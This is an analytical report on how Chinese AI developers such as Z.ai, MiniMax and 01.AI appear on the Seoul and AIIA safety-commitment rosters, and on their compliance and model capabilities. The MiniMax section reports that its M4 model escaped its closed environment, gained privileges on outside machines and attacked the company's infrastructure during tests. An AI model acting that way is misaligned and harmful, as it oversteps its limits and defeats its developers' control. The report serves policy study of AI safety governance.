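# Chinese AI developers in international and domestic safety-commitment rosters

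## Safety-commitment rosters and the Chinese companies that might appear on them

A safety-commitment roster is a published list of companies that have signed a set of promises about developing artificial intelligence safely. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs and then does little risks embarrassment rather than a fine. Governments and industry bodies both draw up these lists. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that works under the guidance of the country's industry ministry, issued a domestic counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the AIIA commitments). Chinese developers appear unevenly on such lists, which matters to anyone using them to identify the world's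 leading AI companies.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compares the two texts. Both commit companies to red-teaming (attacking their own models to find severe threats), to openness about what the models can and cannot do, and to internal structures that keep the models secure. The Seoul commitments put more weight on redlines, the levels of risk that a company promises not to cross. A company usually sets these out in a safety framework, its published policy on how it assesses severe risks and when it will withhold a model.

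### From invitation to compliance

An invitation, a signature and compliance are separate things, and a roster records only the signature.

According to Singer, the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer now known internationally as Z.ai, signed there. A lack of outreach therefore does not explain why so few Chinese companies signed. But Singer does not name the companies that were approached and did not sign, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular missing company refused or was never invited.

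Compliance is harder still to observe, because outsiders have little published evidence to go on. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. The researchers found published safety results that they could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, and only nine of those models had results published at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813. These numbers are a poor measure of whether any company broke a pledge, because the study starts in 2021, years before either pledge existed, and it counts only published results, so a company that tested every model in private would still score zero.

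Third-party testing only partly fills the gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, published safety evaluations of 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high-risk and nine medium-risk. But CAICT anonymises most of its reported results, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI. Anonymised scores are of little use for checking whether a particular company has kept its commitments.

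### Counting developers with a roster

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. People disagree about which companies qualify, and technical evidence takes work to gather. Developers often don't disclose the relevant facts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) as "Unknown" for many leading systems in its model database and "Speculative" for others.

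A roster is much easier to use because it is public and dated, and it names companies that anyone can count. Singer uses the two 2024 lists in roughly this way, observing that most of the companies behind powerful generative models had signed at least one of them. That is a reasonable claim about the reach of the pledges. But it is easy to go on to treat the signatories as the set of frontier developers, which is a problem because a company's presence on a roster reflects its willingness to sign as well as its technical standing.

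A company's decision to sign a safety commitment may have little to do with how good its models are. Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives the AIIA commitments particular weight in China, where industry initiatives tend to follow government priorities. A Chinese company with modest models might therefore sign to help its relations with the ministry. A company with excellent models might stay off a foreign list because it sees little to gain abroad, or because it would rather not promise to withhold a product.

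A count that is meant to include every frontier developer is a census. To find out how well a roster serves as one, an analyst needs a reference list, meaning a list of developers that somebody drew up independently of any pledge. Two fractions then describe the match:

- Coverage is the share of companies on the reference list that also appear on the roster. Low coverage means that the roster misses developers.
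- Precision is the share of companies on the roster that also appear on the reference list. Low precision means that the roster includes companies that are not frontier developers, at least by that list's standard.

The total number of names alone is not a good test of a roster's accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a roster has 20 names, the reference list has 10, and eight names appear on both. Coverage is 8/10, or 80%, and precision is 8/20, or 40%. The roster includes most of the right names, but its total is twice the true number. Errors can also cancel out, so that if both lists have 10 names but share only five, the total is correct even though half of the roster's names are wrong.

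### Nine Chinese developers

Both fractions are only as reliable as the reference list. For China, the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis study are a usable list because the firm chose them to study how developers disclose safety tests, rather than to check who had signed which commitments.

| Company | Main model family | Type of company |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud-computing group |
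| ByteDance | Doubao / Seed | Social-media group, creator of TikTok |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Messaging and games group |
| Baidu | ERNIE | Search-engine company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | AI developer that grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | AI start-up with Alibaba as a backer |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | GLM | AI developer with roots in Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M series | Specialist AI developer |
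| StepFun | Step | AI start-up |

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were large internet businesses long before they trained language models. The other five mainly build AI, and they have grown quickly. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu AI in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By July its market value was about $65 billion, on 2025 revenue of $105 million.

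Other sources would give somewhat different lists of companies. A chart on the *MiniMax-M4* page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, plots 30 selected models from 18 developers. Eight of the developers are Chinese, and they are the same companies as in the table, without ByteDance. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Any roster would cover a much smaller share of those dozens than of a list of eight or nine.

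Many of these companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes open-weight language models as quickly taking centre stage when Chinese developers scrambled to build their own systems after ChatGPT launched in 2022. Publishing the weights affects what a safety promise can achieve. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw access later, but CAISI notes that whoever hosts an open-weight model can get round its safeguards.

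MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026 as a paid service, and Artificial Analysis lists it as proprietary. But the company had said earlier that it planned to publish the weights once internal and outside safety evaluations were complete, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news item *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

### Where their best models stand in late 2026

Chinese developers trail the leading American ones, by a margin that depends a good deal on how one measures it.

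Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the top score, 65, for the model that the US company Anthropic released in November 2026. The highest-scoring Chinese models in early December were MiniMax M4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, both at 47. Models with publicly downloadable weights scored lower. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in late October, the best of them were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both at 32, below the 36 of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

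The October revision shows how much such numbers depend on the choice of tests. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under the old set of tests and 12 points behind under the new one, though no model had changed. (Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although Moonshot AI had not yet published its weights.) Tests with private questions or held-back answers make up 60% of the new score. The gap may have widened because the Chinese models had benefited more from familiar public tests, or because the old tests had become too easy to separate strong models from very strong ones.

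CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, fit both readings. On a public set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, it scored 75.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 41.7% against 78.0%. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two of Anthropic's then-recent flagships, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era, so a single fixed set of tests will misjudge the gap over time.

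The deficit also varies by skill. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, with 67%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 37%, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Many analysts prefer to state the gap in time: how long ago did the best American models perform as well as the best Chinese ones do now? For the years from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months on its own composite index, with a low of four and a high of 14. Estimates for 2026 fall mostly inside that range:

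- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. DeepSeek's own technical paper conceded three to six months, as CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, reports.
- GLM-5.2 matched the overall level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.
- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 where the leading closed models had stood six to seven months before.

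China's high point of the year came in July, when Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. The model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of the comparison site Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. However, in a joint preliminary assessment, the British and American AI testing institutes found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The American lead has since widened on at least one measure. Between late October and early December, the gap between the best Chinese model and the top model on the Intelligence Index grew from 12 points to 18, mostly because of Claude Fable 5.2. Hardware probably explains part of the lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to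 the United States and about 10% to China.

The ranking of Chinese AI developers changes faster than their gap with US developers. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model. By the following spring, CFR thought DeepSeek V4 was the likely leader, though only narrowly. In June, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world, and Kimi K3 came out a month later. MiniMax's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 19 with M3 to 47 with M4, bringing it from far behind the leaders to level with Moonshot AI in a single release. A roster from 2024 can't reflect these changes, and a reference list will also miss them unless someone keeps it updated.

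How many of the nine companies count as frontier developers depends on how "near" is interpreted in the definition. If the term covers only companies that have held the top position, none qualifies on Epoch AI's data through 2025, since every model at the frontier from 2023 onwards came from the United States. If a lag of about eight months is allowed, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have a good claim, and MiniMax M4's score gives MiniMax much the same claim as Moonshot AI. Alibaba probably belongs with them because, according to 凤凰网, its Qwen4 Max scored 26% on a demanding coding test on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25%. SemiAnalysis also counts ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun among China's leading developers, but that is a weaker credential than being near the world's frontier.

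## Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI on the Seoul list

Sixteen organisations had agreed to the Seoul commitments when the two host governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* repeated the description of the deal as a "historic first" and pointed to the signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. But most of the signatories were American, and Zhipu AI was the only Chinese one. Four more companies joined in February 2025, two of them Chinese.

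| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

### What the signatories promised

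The full text, which readers can find in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, consists of a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. Three of the promises do most of the work:

- Each company sets thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them.
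- Each company publishes a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit in the series, which took place in Paris in February 2025.
- If a company cannot bring a model's risks below its thresholds, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

For example, a company might decide not to accept a model that can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. It writes this down as a threshold and tests each new model against it. If a model gets close, the company adds safeguards, such as further training or request filters, and tests again. If the safeguards keep failing, the company shelves the model.

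The companies choose the thresholds themselves. They should take advice from "trusted actors", which can include their home governments, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because there is no common threshold, Zhipu AI could consult officials in Beijing, OpenAI could consult officials in Washington, and the two could tolerate quite different risks while both met their commitments.

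The signatories also agreed to a longer list of good practices. They would be open about their models' abilities, let outsiders join in red-teaming, protect unreleased weights from theft, encourage third parties to report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated audio and video. They would also assign people and money to all this.

Whether a company has published a framework is the best single test of compliance, because anyone can look for the document. Outsiders can't see how many people a company has assigned to risk assessment, or whether it measured how close a model came to a threshold. Publication is still a fairly low bar, since a company can meet it with a vague document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a harder test, which is possible only when a framework is public. It scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established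 risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

A signatory that has published nothing has two possible defences. One is an exception in the transparency paragraph, which lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The exception covers details of how a company carries out its promises, which the company should still share privately with trusted actors such as its home government. It is hard to read as permission to have no public framework, because the promise to publish one is made separately in the preamble.

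The other is the definition of frontier AI, since the commitments apply only to frontier models. AGORA's copy defines these as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, that excludes any company a few months behind the leaders, and the best Chinese models have usually been about seven months behind. A Chinese signatory could therefore argue that it has never had a model that the thresholds apply to. That argument is weak because it would also excuse most of the other signatories, and because a company that signs a pledge about its frontier models has presumably accepted that it has some or soon will.

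Open-weight developers face the additional difficulty that they can't recall published weights, so they have to do all their threshold testing before release. The Seoul commitments barely address this. They have provisions for securing unreleased weights, but no separate rule for deciding when to release them. The difficulty applies to Zhipu AI and 01.AI more than to most of the American signatories.

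### The only Chinese name at the summit

By 2024 Zhipu AI was a substantial business. Singer ranks it third in China by share of the market for selling language models to companies. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reports that Zhipu's backers included Tencent, Xiaomi and companies in the Alibaba group.

The organisers had also approached other Chinese developers because, according to Singer, they had realised that support from companies in the world's second frontier AI power would be critical. Singer adds that the companies that did not join were not necessarily uninterested.

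Singer does not explain why Zhipu AI accepted, and the company's later behaviour offers only hints. In the *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, and a panel of outside experts grade eight AI companies on safety. The index records that Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. No other leader of the eight companies had signed it. Zhipu AI also answered the institute's questionnaires in 2025 and 2026, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

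The company's leaders seem unusually willing to deal with foreign safety organisations. But all of this engagement came after the summit, and signing at Seoul may have encouraged it rather than the reverse. As a start-up that sells to businesses, the company could also have signed for the credibility, and no public evidence rules that out.

### Two more Chinese names in February 2025

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments at the summit and for almost nine months afterwards. On 7 February 2025, the British government added MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and Magic to its online list. Three of the 20 companies listed were then Chinese, up from one of 16, and China became the second most common home country after the United States. Writers still often call Zhipu AI the only Chinese signatory, although this is no longer true.

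The mistake is easy to make because the change received little publicity. The page history of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that additional organisations had joined but does not name them. MLex noticed the update the same day, but the ministry responsible did not respond to its request for comment. Older descriptions stayed in circulation. Singer's article, which lists Zhipu AI as the only Chinese company, was correct when it was published on 28 January 2025, ten days before the update. AGORA's copy of the commitments dates from September 2024 and has the original 16 names, so anyone who counts from it today will get the wrong total.

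The official list doesn't seem to have changed since. In June 2026, the government's page still showed a last-updated date of 7 February 2025.

MiniMax, backed by Alibaba and Tencent, built chatbots that play characters and models that handle several kinds of media. 01.AI specialised in open-weight language models and was founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese investor and former executive at Google and Microsoft. Two American companies, Magic and Nvidia, joined with them. Magic was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, by automating research and programming. Nvidia mainly designed chips.

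Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign around the time of the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. MiniMax and 01.AI signed on the Friday before the summit, which began on Monday, the deadline for frameworks. It would be unreasonable to expect either company to meet that deadline in three days. It is more useful to examine what they and Zhipu AI, which had nine months' more notice, have published since.

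### Z.ai's missing framework

Two accounts from late 2025 differ on Zhipu AI, by then calling itself Z.ai. In October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. In November, a Future of Life Institute indicator sheet listed Z.ai as a signatory with a published framework and implementation in progress.

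The institute's full report, which followed in December, resolves most of the conflict. It repeats the entry from the indicator sheet but adds that Z.ai had described its framework as published when answering the institute's survey, and that the institute then found no such document online. The indicator sheet had presented the company's unverified answer as a finding. The report's detailed comparison of companies' frameworks also lists "No safety framework publicly found" for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

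The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 with evidence up to 3 June, lists the framework as not published. This time Z.ai agreed. When asked about the framework's status, the company chose the option that it had no official one "published (yet)".

Elmgren, Singer and Guest were right about Z.ai, which has no public framework to date. Z.ai could have published one and then taken it down, but the institute had already looked for one in 2025 and found none. It is more likely that the earlier answer was wrong, or that someone at the company counted an internally circulated document as "published".

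Z.ai's other answers are a reason to treat the surveys with caution. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company gave the same reply about its framework, as did OpenAI, which had actually published one. The institute also asked whether companies had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, and Z.ai's reply changed each time.

| Survey edition | Has the company published a safety framework? | Does it have a plan for controlling AGI? |
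|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Yes, implementation in progress | Yes, but unpublished because its models are not yet AGI |
| Winter 2025 | Yes, implementation in progress | No, but working on one |
| Summer 2026 | No | Yes, but unpublished because the field is changing fast and many uncertainties remain |

A company might drop a plan and write a new one within a year, but it seems at least as likely that different employees filled in the forms, or that nobody checked the answers against the previous edition.

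The survey has more information on the parts of the Seoul text that concern internal practice, but these are the company's own claims. Z.ai reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had a written emergency plan with a named person in charge and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. In the winter 2025 edition it also reported a live emergency drill, which it had not claimed in the summer, and put its technical safety staff at 20 to 30 people. That count included the post-training team, which at most companies does a good deal of ordinary product work.

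If these answers are accurate, Z.ai has some of the measures that a safety framework would describe. However, the rollback works only for models that Z.ai hosts itself.

Another survey question, more directly relevant to open-weight models, is whether developers train a copy of a model to be good at something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack, to find out before release how much harm a determined user could do with it. In summer 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had run such tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, as well as for persuasion and political uses. In the 2026 survey, it reported testing no more than two areas and named only one, deceptive alignment and autonomy, which is roughly the risk that a model hides its aims and acts on its own. The company may have narrowed its testing as its models became more capable, or it may again have answered the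 question differently.

Other signatories besides Z.ai also have no published framework. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts 12 companies with published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. The institute's 2026 index lists the French company Mistral AI, like Z.ai, as a signatory with no published framework.

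Still, the Chinese companies did worse than the rest. If none of the three had published anything, as Elmgren, Singer and Guest's verdict implies, then by METR's figure up to 12 of the other 17 had, or about 70%. Those companies include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, so companies outside the United States and much smaller than Google were able to publish. China also has people who know how to write such a document. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a Seoul signatory, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a risk-management framework in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers.

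Signing at Seoul has also done little to set Z.ai apart from Chinese companies that did not sign. In the 2026 index, the expert panel gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which never signed. The institute attributes both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. It considers Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, but Z.ai's overall score was only slightly higher than Alibaba Cloud's, at 0.88 to 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

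### Two releases by Z.ai in 2026

The gap matters more now than it did in 2024 because Z.ai's models have become much more capable. On 16 June 2026, about two weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. CAISI found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February without publishing the weights. Under the Seoul text, Z.ai should by then have told the public what level of cyber risk would stop it from releasing a model, and how it had decided that GLM-5.2 was below that level.

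Z.ai was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model in August and compared it with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, but held back the weights, citing safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a governance researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in this way before. Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks.

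This delay was the closest any of the three Chinese signatories had come to acting on the promise to withhold a dangerous model, but by late October Artificial Analysis was ranking GLM-5.3 among the models with downloadable weights. A safety framework would normally explain what changed between August and October, because it would state the threshold in advance and describe the test the model had to pass. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai had found a way to reduce the risk or had only waited.

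Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, as with any open-weight model. The refusal training comes with the weights, but a skilled user can often remove it with further training.

Even so, the episode is some evidence that Z.ai's signature was more than a formality. The company accepted a commercial cost and gave a public reason consistent with the spirit of the Seoul commitments. It is unclear whether those commitments influenced the decision. Chinese regulators, foreign criticism or worry about the model itself could each have led to the same decision.

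### MiniMax and the M4 release

There is less evidence about MiniMax. The Future of Life Institute does not grade it, so there are no survey answers to compare with the public record. The clearest statement about its compliance is Elmgren, Singer and Guest's October 2025 verdict on the Chinese signatories in general, which does not discuss individual companies. MiniMax is not known to have published a safety framework since then, although foreign researchers could miss a document on its Chinese-language website for a while.

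MiniMax's M4 drew level with the best Chinese models in December 2026. Until then, one could have argued that MiniMax's place on the Seoul list hardly mattered, because its models were well behind the frontier.

MiniMax's account of M4 describes the kind of severe risk that the Seoul text addresses. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that, in tests and during training, the model broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. The model also found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It chained vulnerabilities together to escape its closed environment, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's infrastructure. The company strengthened its internal defences as a result.

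MiniMax then restricted some of the model's capabilities in the public version and said it would offer them to a small group of approved research institutions in China. It had also planned to finish internal and outside safety evaluations before publishing the weights.

Much of this is what a company following the commitments would do. MiniMax looked for dangerous abilities, told the public about some of them, and limited access before a general release. Ma's article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in presenting the country's companies as responsible, but few companies would invent something as unflattering as their own model attacking their systems.

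The disclosures leave out the risk thresholds that the Seoul text called for. If MiniMax had decided before testing that an escape from a closed environment was intolerable, then M4 crossed its threshold, and the company should be able to show which safeguards brought the risk back down. If it had set a different threshold, the public should know what it was. A company that decides case by case may still make good decisions, but they are harder to predict, and it is more tempted to adjust its standards when it has an expensive new model ready to sell.

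The commitments allow MiniMax to withhold the technical details of M4's attacks, since publishing them could help criminals. Publishing its thresholds would be much less dangerous, and the companies on METR's list have published theirs.

### 01.AI and the ageing of a roster

01.AI joined the Seoul list on the same day as MiniMax, and Elmgren, Singer and Guest's verdict applies to both. 01.AI is not known to have published a framework either. It has also become doubtful whether the company still belongs on a list of frontier developers.

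01.AI is not among the nine leading Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's study or the eight on Artificial Analysis's chart of selected models, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it. Each list was compiled for a particular purpose, so one absence would mean little, but all three together suggest that by 2026 analysts no longer considered 01.AI a company worth following.

01.AI has also reportedly stopped training its largest models. That would explain its absence from the other lists, but the absence doesn't confirm the reports, because a company can keep training large models that outsiders don't find impressive. If the reports are right, 01.AI is no longer a frontier developer, and its Seoul commitments have lost most of their practical effect, because it can keep its promise to withhold dangerous frontier models without doing anything.

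The Seoul commitments have no technical test for joining, no expiry date for signatures and no procedure for removing a company that has changed its business or ignored its promises, so nothing in them would take 01.AI off the list. The British government has updated the page once since 2024, and only added names. 01.AI and Zhipu AI also signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology", a literal translation of its Chinese name, so a reader comparing the two rosters could easily miss it.

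MiniMax and 01.AI have diverged since they signed. Both were then Chinese start-ups of moderate reputation, and it was hard to tell which would matter more. Twenty-two months later, MiniMax shares the highest Chinese score on a leading index, while 01.AI is missing from the comparison. The Seoul roster still lists both alongside Zhipu AI, so anyone who uses it to count China's frontier developers in late 2026 will get three, one of which probably no longer belongs in the count.

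## The December 2024 commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AIIA commitments, whereas only three are now on the Seoul list. Those three also signed the AIIA commitments, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which have not signed the Seoul text. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the AIIA commitments were the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety.

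### The alliance, the institute and the ministry

A government research institute, CAICT, wrote the pledge, which is nominally industry self-regulation. CAICT says in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance released in January 2026, that it researched, drafted and issued the commitments through the alliance. CAICT is the AIIA's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) backs both organizations.

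Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* credits CAICT with a central role in setting national AI standards, evaluating models and organising corporate commitments. A company that turns down the pledge will probably deal with CAICT again, for instance when it wants to influence a technical standard.

Governments were involved in both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge, but the organisers of the Chinese pledge have more authority over its signatories. Only two of the 20 Seoul companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, come from either host country, whereas all 17 AIIA signatories are Chinese. Two of the 17, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, belong to state-owned groups.

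### How voluntary the pledge is

The AIIA commitments are separate from the compulsory powers that Chinese regulators have over AI products. Under rules from July 2023, a company must register any chatbot or image generator offered to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, counts 302 registrations since the rules came in, 238 of them in 2024. To register, the developer tests its model on a bank of questions, mostly about political content, discrimination and commercial violations, and gives the internet regulators access before release. Both the provincial and the national authority must approve.

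By comparison, the pledge is voluntary and has no binding enforcement. Moonshot AI was not among the first signatories and still released one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

The pressure to sign is softer and comes from the weight that MIIT's support carries in China. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025, less than three months after they signed, on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used in safety evaluations. The Seoul text doesn't give any organisation the job of requesting such reports. Concordia AI takes CAICT's request as a sign that it seriously intended the companies to carry out the pledge.

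CAICT's own statement, carried by Secrss, calls the safety commitments voluntary but also says that China "actively promotes" them among its leading AI companies. The word "voluntary" probably means very little for China Mobile, because the state that promotes the commitments also owns the company. It means more for a private start-up, but such a company still had a good reason to sign, whatever it thought about AI risk.

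### The six commitments

The Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which covers both safety (whether a system causes harm) and security (whether an attacker can break into it). This helps explain why a pledge on AI safety includes so much about encryption and servers. The AGORA archive has an English version of the full text, listed as the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The text opens with a short preamble about development and "AI for good", followed by six numbered commitments.

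**Commitment I** covers organisation. Each signatory promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and manage those risks throughout a system's life. It also promises to set out clearly how it finds and reduces risks, to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", and to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

The commitments' text doesn't define "baseline", and CAICT has since used the word in two ways. In its advice on developing models, a safety baseline is a minimum standard that a company sets at the design stage and uses to choose between models. But CAICT also applies the word to OpenAI's system of risk levels, which it describes as allowing OpenAI to deploy only models rated medium risk or lower. A signatory can therefore read the promise as ordinary quality control or as a duty to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

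The clause on "appropriate" measures for open-source releases is just as open to interpretation, though it is notable because several signatories release their model weights openly. CAICT concedes in the same report that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models, but the pledge doesn't specify what a company should do instead.

In **Commitment II**, signatories promise to have red-teaming experts test each model before releasing or updating it. For large models, the priority is how safely and reliably they understand, reason and make decisions, and how they perform in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The commitment clearly covers a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, but it covers a model that helps someone make a nerve agent only through the general duty to test. Signatories don't promise to let outsiders test their models or to take any particular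 action if a model fails.

A benchmark that the AIIA and CAICT launched in April 2024 gives some idea of what the drafters had in mind. It covered data security, content and the ethics of science and technology. Concordia AI found that it dealt mostly with ordinary content problems, though it had some questions on hazardous chemicals and on whether a model showed hostility to humanity.

**Commitment III** covers data. Signatories protect their training data against poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious material for a model to learn from. They also encrypt the data a system handles in use, limit who can see it, and prevent the model from leaking it. For example, the terms of a contract that one customer uploads to a chatbot should not appear in an answer to someone else.

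**Commitment IV** extends this to the hardware and software on which AI runs. Companies commit to monitoring these systems, running regular penetration tests and reporting the weaknesses they find. They also commit to deciding in advance who is responsible for what in an incident, and to making improvements afterwards.

CAICT cites a weakness in Ollama, a free tool that lets organisations run models such as DeepSeek's on their own machines, as an example. By default, Ollama left a network port open with no login, so a stranger could reach the model, steal sensitive material or shut the service down. DeepSeek's signature does little to fix this problem, because DeepSeek doesn't run those machines.

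Under **Commitment V**, on transparency, signatories disclose their safety measures and give clear information about a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They can use "model documentation, service agreements, or others" to warn the public about risks. This is a low standard, since few people read service agreements and a company could meet it without publishing any test results.

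Under **Commitment VI**, on frontier research, companies pledge to study the risks of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and of embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines, and to share their findings with the public. The risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

Those "uncontrollable elements" are the closest the pledge comes to the severe risks at the centre of the Seoul commitments, and signatories promise only to study them. According to Concordia AI, CAICT published four reports in the last four months of 2024 that discussed frontier risks, including loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT also drafted the pledge, so it is unlikely to have simply forgotten these risks.

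### The 17 first signatories

Like 01.AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax are hard to recognise in AGORA's English copy. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", because its Chinese name means something like "deep seeking", and MiniMax appears under the name of its Shanghai company, Xiyu. Concordia AI's two accounts of the signing list nine of the companies under their familiar names, including these three.

| Company | Legal name in the English copy (shortened) | Main business |
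|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) | Large-model developer |
| Ant Group | Ant Technology Group | Large-model developer |
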